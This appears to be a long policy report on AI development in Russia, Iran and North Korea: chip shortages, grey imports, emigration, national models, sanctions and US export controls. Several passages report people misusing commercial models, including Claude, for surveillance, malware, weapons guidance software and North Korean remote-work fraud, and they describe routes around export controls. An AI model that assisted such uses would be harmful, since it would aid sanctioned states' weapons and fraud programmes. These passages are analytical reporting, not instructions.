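Nvidia's main AI chips have been off limits to Russia since 2022. The country's imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. This count misses some shipments through third countries, so the real fall was probably smaller.

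Grey imports replaced part of the lost supply for a while. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that thousands of servers reached Russia this way in 2024 but only dozens in 2026. If that is right, the 80 B300 servers that a Chinese reseller offered Russian customers in October would be about as many as the whole country had been getting over several months. RFE/RL (2025) reported that some of the trade went through Kazakhstan, where sellers could not get chips quickly or in large quantities.

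Russian AI developers are also short of money. Together they have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, according to bne IntelliNews. At the autumn 2026 price on China's grey market, $2.5 billion would buy about 890 of the 8,000 B300 servers that the Grok 4 example needs.

Russian companies sometimes present imported hardware as their own. The Insider found that servers on the government's lists of domestic products contain foreign parts. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a company that advertises a "sovereign architecture" because it fits more AI chips on a board than Western servers do. The chips come from the grey market, so the company still depends on foreign suppliers.

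Before it invaded Ukraine, Russia designed its own processors, the Baikal and the Elbrus, but TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. TSMC stopped deliveries after the invasion, leaving more than 300,000 finished or half-finished Baikal chips stuck in Taiwan. Russia then approached the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, which were unwilling to help because they feared American sanctions. The first Baikal chips designed for AI should appear in about 2029 or 2030.

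The remaining option is Chinese AI chips. Sberbank said in May 2026 that it was looking for some to run GigaChat, but Chinese producers serve domestic customers first, and bne IntelliNews expects Russian companies to wait for years. Still, T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips* describes a closed AI computing system at Moscow State University that already uses Chinese chips.

Katerina Tikhonova directs the university's AI institute. T-invariant identifies her as Vladimir Putin's daughter and says she now oversees a significant part of Russian AI education and research. Saddam Hussein similarly put his son-in-law in charge of Iraq's bomb program. But a family appointment doesn't prove that the work is bad, and the best-known Russian models come from Sberbank and Yandex.

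In Russia, electricity is scarce mainly where the developers are. Estimates of the capacity of all Russian data centres range from 1.2 to 2.6 gigawatts, so the 200 megawatts in the Grok 4 example would take 8 to 17 per cent of the total, a large share for one project. Russia generates far more electricity than its data centres use, but utilities around Moscow refuse to connect new sites, and Russian banks said in 2024 that finding land for a 60-megawatt centre could take up to three years.

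CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the Russian government plans to increase the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, about what 1,000 H100s can do at the precision used for AI training. If officials mean the higher precision scientists use for physics, at which an H100 is about 15 times slower, the target would equal about 15,000 H100s. Either number is far below the 145,000 in the example from 2025.

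### The people who left and the people who stayed

More than 100,000 technology workers have left Russia since 2022, according to Gateway House, an Indian think tank. The team behind Kandinsky, Sberbank's image generator, lost many of its specialists soon after launching it in the summer of 2022. According to a source who spoke to RFE/RL, one developer joked that nearly all of Russia's best people in the field had ended up in one rented flat in Yerevan, Armenia.

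Arkady Volozh, the founder of the Russian technology company Yandex, set up Nebius in the Netherlands, and in 2025 it signed a contract worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, by the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026), uses Nebius as an example in arguing that Russia has plenty of talent but lacks secure property rights and independent courts. It also argues that concentrated political power always leads to stagnation. China's AI companies are obvious evidence against that general rule, but the argument fits Russia better, because people as capable as Volozh chose to build their companies elsewhere.

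Russia still has enough engineers to run GigaChat and retrain Qwen. The government wants universities to turn out 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from about 3,000 in 2022. New graduates will not soon replace people who have already trained large models, and the best of them will be able to leave too. Gateway House takes a more favourable view, noting that few other sanctioned countries have a working AI industry. Russia's is stronger than those of many medium-sized countries, but it is a long way from the frontier.

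### A law that allows for dependence

Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law on 26 July 2026. It covers models with at least a billion weights and creates two privileged classes. A Russian developer must control a "sovereign" model from start to finish and be able to reproduce it fully. A "national" model may contain openly licensed foreign parts. Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a government check that they comply with Russian law and "traditional" values. The detailed rules for the two classes take effect in March 2027.

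GigaChat might qualify as sovereign, but Alice AI hardly could, because Yandex can't reproduce the Qwen weights it started from. Rosneft, the state oil company, had objected to an earlier draft of the law that required purely domestic development. It argued that Russia lacked the computing power and Russian-language data for this, according to United24 Media's *Inside Russia’s sovereign AI plan and why it may not work*. The second class in the final law addresses that objection.

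It is less clear how much the state has shaped the models' answers. A 2025 study cited by the Atlantic Council found that GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused politically sensitive questions. When iva put 21 such questions to the downloadable GigaChat 3, it refused two in English and three in Russian, and three of its Russian answers had a pro-Russian slant. Qwen's answers to 19 of the 21 questions about China favoured the Chinese Communist Party. This was one person's quick check with Claude as the judge, but Sberbank may apply much of its censorship through filters around its public GigaChat service and less in the weights.

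### AI in Russian drones

Russia has got further with AI on the battlefield. CSIS, an American think tank, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat in Ukraine. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted drones found no equipment for an operator to control them by radio, but enough onboard computing power to recognise objects and choose among them. The drones flew under heavy jamming, selected targets and used painted markings to recognise one another.

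All of this needs only small, cheap processors that any electronics distributor can sell, not a frontier model or an H100. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems and traced more than half to companies headquartered in the United States. Russia's AI strategy concentrates on applying models that others have developed and does not present the country as a competitor in frontier research. The war gives Russian engineers constant practice at applying such models.

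### Iran's universities

Iran has better scientists than its isolation might suggest. Sharif University of Technology in Tehran educates excellent engineers and mathematicians. One graduate, Maryam Mirzakhani, in 2014 became the first woman to win the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. By then she was a professor at Stanford, and many other Sharif graduates work abroad.

Iran's output of research has fallen behind its neighbours'. Its share of papers at international AI conferences was once 1.9 per cent, the largest in the region, but has been 0.5 per cent since 2022, which puts it fourth. Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped* gives the numbers:

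| Year | Iranian papers at AI conferences |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 631 |
| 2014 | 245 |
| 2017 | 488 |
| 2023 | 355 |

The newspaper attributes the early fall to sanctions, smaller research budgets and changes in science policy. These figures are credible because an official outlet has no reason to make Iran look weaker than it is.

Iranian officials prefer to cite other figures, such as the country's 2,728 open-source AI projects in 2023, up from almost none in 2010. Such a project can be anything from a widely used program to a student exercise. Hossein Afshin, the official in charge of science and technology, said in December 2025 that Iran had risen from 33rd to 30th worldwide for AI research on the Nature Index, a count of articles in leading journals. He also said that Iran ranked between 14th and 17th in its region, which is hard to reconcile with fourth place in the other count unless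 he meant a much larger region.

Iranian companies have suffered from politics as well as sanctions. In the 2010s, Kiselev writes, sanctions protected them from foreign competition, and local versions of Amazon and Uber flourished. Members of the elite then took over the successful ones, and many entrepreneurs gave up. An AI company would need years of investment before it earned anything, so its founders would have even more reason to fear a takeover.

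### The platform at Sharif

Most of the Iranian models that outsiders can examine are small and adapted from foreign ones. PersianMind, from researchers at the University of Tehran, is based on Meta's Llama 2, and Dorna, from the Iranian company Part, is based on Llama 3. Nobody has published evidence of a large Iranian model trained from scratch.

The government's main project is a national AI platform, which it developed with Sharif and presented in 2025. Such a platform gives companies and ministries shared models and computing power inside the country, so they can keep working if foreign services cut them off. Officials claimed a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At the precision used in AI training, that is the capacity of 400 H100s. They would need about 99 years for the Grok 4 example, but less than six months to train a model like Abu Dhabi's largest K2 Horizon.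 If Iran measured capacity at the precision used in scientific computing, the machine would be about 15 times as powerful, but still far too small to train a frontier model.

Nobody outside Iran has confirmed the figure or published a reliable list of the chips. Iran can't legally buy Nvidia's AI chips, so it has to rely on the grey market, where buyers could plausibly collect a few hundred. If the claim is exaggerated, Iran is even further from training a large model.

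A strike damaged the platform in April 2026, during the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. The vice-presidency for science says that the core of the platform and its software survived. It promised to restore the service within days and to use private companies' computers to replace lost capacity. A government at war has reason to understate its losses, but the claim about the software is easy to believe because a copy of a model can be kept in another building. Iran would find it much harder to replace chips than a country that can order them from Nvidia.

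### Iranian use of foreign AI

Iran's security services can use foreign AI models without waiting for the platform. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Iranian users had used Claude for domestic surveillance, to write malware and to research how to target American warships. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* (2026) discusses this report and a case from Yemen, where a weapons team in territory held by the Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran, used Claude to write guidance software. The team's rocket test apparently failed. It then used AI to investigate the failure and built simulation tools that would work offline if it lost access to Claude.

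Hamdi Malik, who wrote the Washington Institute article, thinks the cases Anthropic caught suggest what Iran may be doing with open-weight models, whose use no company can monitor. This suspicion is reasonable, since a team that prepared for losing access to Claude would certainly think of downloading a model, but it isn't evidence of how common such use is.

### North Korea's researchers

North Korea has worked on AI for about three decades. In 1998 its programmers released Eunbyul, which plays the board game Go. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) lists a government AI institute founded in 2013 and university courses in AI since 2018. The research covers practical matters such as drought forecasts, vibration in hydroelectric turbines and the arrangement of fuel in nuclear reactors.

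Some of North Korea's AI work is military. In 2022, two North Korean researchers described a battle simulation in which a program learned by trial and reward. It earned points for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy and for how long it survived. The researchers cited a Chinese military researcher's work on air combat. The technique is standard and the scale seems small. 38 North describes the simulations as embryonic.

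North Korea's published output on AI is tiny. For 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), Hyuk Kim searched an international database for about 800 technical terms and found 161 papers with North Korean authors between 2017 and 2023, out of more than 2.5 million. That put the country 145th of 160, about level with Togo. Kim warns that the database leaves out North Korea's own journals and that his search terms also catch papers that aren't really about AI. A secretive state will also not publish its most sensitive work, so the count is a better measure of North Korea's isolation than of its ability.

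North Korea's researchers are not completely isolated. The papers had co-authors from at least 12 countries, although the UN banned scientific cooperation with North Korea in 2016. About 70 of the papers involved Chinese institutions, several of them near the border, and one North Korean author had earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in China. Some of the projects may have begun before the ban. One 2017 paper listed the same Chinese grants as a paper from 2016.

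Russia now offers North Korea another route to foreign expertise. Kim Kwang Hyok, who heads the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, told a pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan in 2025 that North Korea was sending students, interns and researchers to Russia and other countries, though he admitted that sanctions were a serious obstacle (The Moscow Times, *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia*, 2025). Russia has lost many of its own specialists, but it can still teach North Koreans a good deal. GigaChat's developers, for instance, have trained models on a scale that nobody in Pyongyang is known to have attempted.

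North Korea has clever programmers. Students from two of its universities took the top four places in a 2023 online contest run by HackerEarth, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. The ruling party announced new university AI departments in July 2025, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs*. But a programming contest takes only a few hours and one computer. Winning one suggests that someone could become a good hacker, but it is little evidence of whether they could manage a training run on thousands of chips.

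### The chips and the chatbot

The hardware known from public sources is old or modest. In reports from 2025 and 2026, South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy named Nvidia's Tesla P100 and its GeForce gaming cards among the chips North Korean researchers use. The P100 dates from 2016, and the Grok 4 example would take about 7 million of them.

In October 2026 North Korea showed its first publicly promoted chatbot, "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom", at a technology exhibition in Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung University's AI institute made it with Phurunhanul Trading, a company that also sells smartphones, according to Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*. The chatbot answers in Korean and English. The questions on the screen included one about software for making video games and one about what to take for a headache.

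Users see a notice to ask only about science and technology and to avoid political or "uncultured" questions. The system sorts each question into a category before answering. Martyn Williams of 38 North thinks this step could also block forbidden subjects, but the demonstration did not show whether it does. The notice suggests that the underlying model can cover many more subjects than its makers would like.

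A banner at the exhibition described a generative model in "our style", a phrase that usually means North Koreans developed something themselves. Williams thinks they more likely took an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Exame's *Coreia do Norte apresenta chatbot que proíbe perguntas sobre política* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis and that North Korea has disclosed neither the model nor the hardware.

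Simple arithmetic supports Williams. If the institute had 16 P100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, it could train a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens in ten days. That is about the least text that makes sense for a model of that size. The model would write fluent sentences but often get facts wrong. Google gives away a version of Gemma with 31 billion weights, which can run on a single gaming card. Training a model of that size at the same ratio of text to weights would take 961 times as much computing, or about 27 years on the same chips.

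North Korea had some language technology before the chatbot. The AI institute's translation program, Ryongma, handles seven foreign languages and has been on the country's smartphones since 2021, according to KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia*. The chatbot may use some of that work to handle Korean. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* reports that Williams also expects the lack of large data centres to limit North Korea's use of the most advanced models.

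### Fraud, hacking and jobs abroad

North Korea has had far more practical success with other countries' AI. Thousands of its programmers work remotely for foreign companies under false identities and send their wages to the state. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes how they use language models to write CVs for particular jobs and to get through interviews. In many cases the worker copied the live subtitles of the interview into a model and read out its answers. From the third quarter of 2025, investigators saw more workers use AI to alter their faces and voices.

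One North Korean worker interviewed for a job at an AI company and, on the same day, heard from about 20 other companies that wanted help with AI development. This account comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, so nobody else can check it, but it suggests a danger greater than the lost wages, because some of these workers have orders to steal their employers' technology. A North Korean employed at an AI company could also learn practical skills that the country can't get from published papers. Foreign investigators have reported that North Korean military intelligence is setting up an AI unit, Research Center 227, near the universities that train its hackers. The unit could use what these workers bring home.

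Hackers use AI to write convincing phishing emails and to fix faults in malicious code. In January 2024 South Korea's intelligence service said that North Korean hackers had used generative AI to look for targets, but apparently not yet in an attack, The Jerusalem Post reported. OpenAI banned accounts linked to North Korea in February 2025, and Anthropic did the same that August after finding that Claude had been used in the job fraud.

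The state seems to reserve these tools for a few trusted people. Kim Il Sung University has used ChatGPT in its teaching (*N. Korea seen using ChatGPT in AI education*, The Korea Times, 2025). Park Min-ju, a South Korean specialist, thinks hackers and elite technicians probably train with it under supervision while ordinary people have no access (*North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*, Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025).

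AI can also help to pay for more AI. Tom's Hardware puts the income from the false workers at hundreds of millions of dollars, and North Korean hackers have stolen about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in a single year, which is around what all of Russia's AI developers together can spend on hardware. But there is no public sign that North Korea has spent such sums on AI chips, and according to 38 North, some of the workers' earnings go to projects such as port development.

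### What the three have in common

None of the three countries is known to have trained a frontier model, but all three benefit from models that American and Chinese companies trained.

| | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GigaChat, Alice AI, T-Pro and others | Small Persian models and a national platform | Fountain of Wisdom, Ryongma |
| Foundations | Mostly Qwen; DeepSeek's design for GigaChat | Llama in the known cases | Undisclosed, perhaps Gemma or Qwen |
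| Chips | Grey imports, now drying up | 400 petaflops claimed before the strike | P100s and gaming cards |
| People | Capable teams, many of whose members have left | Strong universities, many graduates abroad | Good programmers with little experience of large systems |

Russia is well ahead of Iran and North Korea. It can probably train a large model of an older design, and its companies openly sell AI services to businesses. Iran has the scientists to do more than it has done but is short of chips. North Korea is the weakest of the three at building models but may be the best at making money from them, which suggests that a state's skill in building AI is a poor guide to how much harm it can do with it.

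Secrecy makes some of these findings less certain than others. These states are probably not hiding a frontier training run. Sberbank's managers would be unlikely to complain publicly about a chip shortage if the Russian state had 145,000 chips, and even what Iran claims to have is a tiny part of what such a run needs. It would be easier to miss a rented cluster abroad or a modest model that a military institute trained for itself.

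Possession of a model is much harder to rule out, because running a copy takes only a few servers. The public record of misuse is the least complete, because much of it comes from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which can report only on people who used their own services. Their reports will not cover someone in Tehran or Pyongyang who has switched to a downloaded model such as Qwen.

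## What export controls delay and what they miss

Export controls are largely responsible for the chip shortage that Sberbank's managers complain about, but no export law stops those managers from downloading Qwen. American law treats Russia, Iran and North Korea very differently from China, although most of the political argument is about China.

### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Anyone sending a listed item to a restricted destination has to apply for a licence. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each type of application. It nearly always refuses those under a "presumption of denial" and may approve those under "case-by-case review".

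For AI chips, the list relies on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The first rules, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which had slower connections. The October 2023 rules closed this gap. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), they dropped the connection-speed test and added one for performance density, so that buyers could not get around the limit with large numbers of smaller chips.

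TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to foreign-made goods if their makers used certain American technology or machines, as every advanced chip factory does. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that supplying a company also requires a licence, even at an office elsewhere, if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country under an American arms embargo. These countries, which BIS calls Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

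The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps an Entity List of named buyers. A listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed buyers. BIS suspended that rule six weeks later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips, because the headquarters rule already covers any subsidiary of a Chinese or Russian company.

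Controls on chip-making machines depend on allies. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced lithography machines, and the Netherlands and Japan tightened their rules on older ones in 2023. These controls work slowly because they affect how many chips a country can make years later.

### The bans on Iran, North Korea and Russia

American law requires a licence to send almost anything, even an ordinary laptop, to Iran or North Korea. The exceptions are mainly food and medicine. Russia has faced similar, slightly narrower restrictions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan share a list of about 50 types of goods, including processors, that they most want to keep from Russian weapons makers.

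North Korea is also under UN sanctions, which cover knowledge as well as goods. Security Council Resolution 2321, adopted in November 2016, requires all countries to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with anyone who officially represents North Korea or is sponsored by it, except for medical exchanges. A UN committee can approve individual projects in nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing. In other fields, which would include most AI research, the foreign government only has to decide that a project won't help North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes and then notify the committee. China could therefore approve a joint paper on image recognition without breaking the resolution.

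A UN panel of experts used to investigate violations of the sanctions on North Korea and publish its findings. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed their own monitoring team that October, but it has no UN authority, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. The sanctions are still binding, but Russia is now one of the states teaching North Korean students.

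### What the law says in December 2026

The rules on China have changed almost every year since 2022, sometimes in opposite directions. At the beginning of December 2026 the main American measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H200 licensing policy | Sales of older AI chips to China | In force since 15 January 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | Data centres abroad that serve D:5 companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
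| Affiliates rule | Companies that listed buyers own | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Control on model weights | The most advanced closed models | Repealed in November 2026, never enforced |
| AI Overwatch Act | Sales of newer chips, and remote access | Bill, due to go into the defence package |
| Chip Security Act | Location or inventory checks | Bill, due to go into the defence package |
| Match Act | Chip-making machines | Bill, due to go into the defence package |
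| Remote Access Security Act | Clear legal power over cloud access | Passed by the House only |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards for whistleblowers | Passed by the Senate only |

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for some sales to China. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory, qualifies, but the newer B300 is too fast. A laboratory in the United States must test each batch, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number sold to American customers. The exporter must also list any remote users in Iran, North Korea, Russia and several other countries, all of which still face the presumption of denial.

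Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that President Trump wanted the United States to receive 25 per cent of these sales. However, permission to sell has not led to steady trade. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

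The November rule covers renting chips. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, which became two of the largest importers of AI chips. Chip suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will provide D:5 companies with more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and if an operator won't say who its customers are, the law presumes the supplier knew of a violation. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

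The limit would prevent a frontier training run, since the Grok 4 example would take about 53 years on 750 chips. But it would allow smaller projects. Training DeepSeek's V3 on 750 chips would take about five months, and training the largest K2 Horizon model would take less than 100 days. A buyer could also use the chips to run about 90 copies of a large downloaded model. The chip limit alone would not stop a provider from selling computing power to Sberbank or an Iranian ministry, though the sale could bring other American sanctions on the provider.

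BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now claims that the 2023 rules already covered a foreign data centre that served mainly a Chinese company. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, and companies that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to contest it in court.

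The bills are close to becoming law. Eastland reports that leaders of both houses had agreed to put three of them into the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, such as the B300, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chip-making machines and then apply American controls abroad. It would also require American permission to service machines already in China, a softer measure than the ban first proposed.

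The Chip Security Act would require some way to check that exported chips have not gone to a forbidden country. An earlier version passed a House committee 42–0 in March, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) notes that it did not require location tracking. BIS could accept inspections or company declarations instead, and would have up to a year to set the requirement. Nvidia's trade association said the proposed tracking might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia staff told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but at the end of November it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software.

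Export controls protect models less than chips. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open weights. The government never enforced the control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule removed it. A company that sent a closed model to Iran or North Korea would very probably still break the general embargoes.

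Export law does little to prevent distillation so far. In September, American agencies published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distillation, but it is not legally binding. The three bills in the defence package concern chips, access to chips and chipmaking machines. American developers still have to protect themselves, mainly by banning accounts and holding back their best models.

### Did the controls slow China?

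China is the best available test of how export controls affect a country with plenty of engineers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which the 2022 rules allowed. Its engineers used those chips very well, but their success is better evidence of a gap in the early controls than of what a company can do without good chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of its computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on the next generation of models.

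Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that a single Huawei chip was still a generation behind American ones, and that the company made up for this by linking many chips together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips. The research company SemiAnalysis calculated that the system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the time but used about four times as much electricity. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into persistent faults and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

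These admissions are fairly credible because companies don't usually advertise their weaknesses. But complaining about a chip shortage may help persuade Beijing to provide subsidies or Washington to relax the rules.

Critics argue that the controls spurred China to build its own chip industry. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95 per cent to 50 per cent. He was not a neutral judge, but some American officials seem to have shared the concern. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the decision to allow H200 sales partly as an attempt to slow China's move to its own chips.

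China wanted to build up its own chip industry before the controls, and its government set up a large national fund for this in 2014. The controls increased demand for Chinese chips. When Chinese AI companies could no longer legally buy the best American chips, Huawei gained customers who would put up with faults and help correct them.

Buyers in China pay over four times the international price for a B300 server, which is the best evidence that the controls still hurt. They wouldn't pay that if Huawei could supply enough equally good chips. But expensive chips have not kept Chinese models far behind, and AISI's tests suggest that the best open-weight models have been catching up in hacking.

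Distillation explains some of that progress, though nobody knows how much. The controls have probably done more to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve than to lower the quality of their best models. They may also have given the United States a few years' advantage while making China's chip industry stronger in the long run. The two sides in this dispute often judge the controls over different periods, one over the next two years and the other over the next ten.

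### From China to weaker states

The argument that controls push a country to build its own chip industry does not apply to Iran or North Korea. China had factories that could make fairly advanced chips, a company as capable as Huawei, a huge home market, and a large stock of Nvidia chips to use while it developed its own. A ban on Nvidia's chips cannot create an industry in a country that has none of these things. Russia had chip designers, but it lost its manufacturer when TSMC stopped deliveries.

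The evidence that export controls hurt applies better to weak states. If Alibaba is short of computing power, a ministry in Tehran is unlikely to get 145,000 chips. But a weak state that only wants to use AI needs far less computing power than Alibaba, so a shortage that holds back a frontier developer may not affect it.

China's response to the controls also helps weaker states. Anyone can use DeepSeek's published methods for saving computing power, or build on Chinese open-weight models as Russian companies do. If Huawei one day has chips to spare, Russia and Iran could buy from a supplier that depends much less on the United States. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules because Huawei probably designed or made them with American technology. The warning is much less of a deterrent to a bank in Moscow than to one in Dubai, because the Moscow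 bank has less American business to lose.

### When sanctions work

Researchers have disagreed for decades about how often economic sanctions succeed. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted 40 successes in 115 cases up to 1990. Robert Pape reviewed those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. He thought military force had decided 18 of the others.

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that counts of this kind leave out the main effect of sanctions. A government that expects sanctions, and would suffer badly from them, may never start a nuclear weapons programme, so no sanctions follow and nobody records a success. Sanctions then appear to fail because they are imposed on the governments that go ahead, which have little to lose and are the hardest to stop.

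Miller tested whether the threat of American sanctions deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes between 1950 and 2000. American law made the threat credible in 1976 and 1977, when Congress required the government to cut off aid to countries that traded in certain enrichment and reprocessing technology. After that, countries that depended on the United States for trade and security became much less likely to start a programme. Sanctions had a poor record of stopping programmes already under way. Miller also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection and gave up their programmes under American pressure.

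His findings suggest that new threats will achieve little against North Korea, which already faces almost every available sanction and has endured them for decades. Iran and Russia have somewhat more to lose, but not much more that comes from the United States. Threats should work better on the companies and countries that might supply these states. SMIC and Hua Hong refused to make Russia's Baikal processors because they feared American sanctions, and G42 in Abu Dhabi gave up its Chinese equipment to get American chips.

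The comparison with nuclear weapons has a weakness. Most countries have promised not to build a bomb, so a secret bomb project breaks a rule that others will help enforce. No such rule forbids developing AI, and nearly every government openly wants to do so. The United States can threaten a Malaysian data centre that serves a banned customer, but it would find little support for punishing Iran because one of its universities had trained a language model.

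### What controls do to each shortcut

Export controls are strongest against big clusters of chips, because large suppliers and data-centre builders risk their business if they break the law. The controls do much less to stop the sale of 80 servers.

This protection also weakens with time unless BIS lowers its limits. If the computing needed for a given model falls threefold each year, in three years 750 chips could do what 20,000 do now. At that rate, about five years after Grok 4, a customer could train a similar model in 100 days without exceeding the November limit. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, that would be possible after about three years. A lower limit would restrict many harmless businesses, so BIS will face growing pressure not to lower it.

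Laws can discourage experts from working for a sanctioned state, especially North Korea. American sanctions forbid Americans to provide services there, and since 2022 a separate rule has restricted Americans' work on advanced chip production in China. But no control stops an Iranian student from taking home what she learned in Toronto, and these laws are unlikely to deter North Koreans working secretly abroad, who are already breaking the law.

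Export controls do almost nothing to stop a state from downloading models whose weights are public. American export rules generally exempt published software and information, and the repealed control on model weights made the same exception. The US government could persuade Meta or OpenAI to stop releasing weights, but it has less influence over Alibaba, which answers to the Chinese government.

Export controls make distillation only slightly harder for a sanctioned state, which can go through resellers, as Chinese companies allegedly did. Better identity checks would make it harder to collect millions of answers, but they would do little to stop someone who needs a few thousand examples for one narrow task.

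Export controls don't stop someone from stealing an AI model, so the laboratory's own security has to prevent the theft. Chip controls can still limit how many copies the thief runs.

Help from a patron depends on what the patron wants. American law can't compel China to keep Ascend chips from North Korea, and Russia can train North Korean engineers in person. Chinese companies have been cautious so far because many still need American technology or customers. By Miller's argument, American threats will deter them less as they come to depend less on the United States. Controls on China may therefore gradually weaken the influence that now keeps Chinese companies from supplying weaker states.

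### The costs and the critics

Export controls on China cost companies revenue. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and ASML expects to earn about a fifth of its revenue there this year, which the Match Act could reduce. Some of the lost money would have paid for research. That loss might be a reasonable price for keeping frontier chips from a military rival. The bans on Iran and North Korea, however, cost these companies very little because neither country was ever an important customer.

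The controls also annoy friendly countries. Holland & Knight reports that the November rule immediately caused trouble for some chip designers in Israel, because companies based there can't get one of the two kinds of approved status. Malaysia and Brazil now need American permission to buy chips for their own businesses. In June, users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 when the United States restricted it. Governments that have had this experience will take more interest in Chinese chips and models, even if these are not as good.

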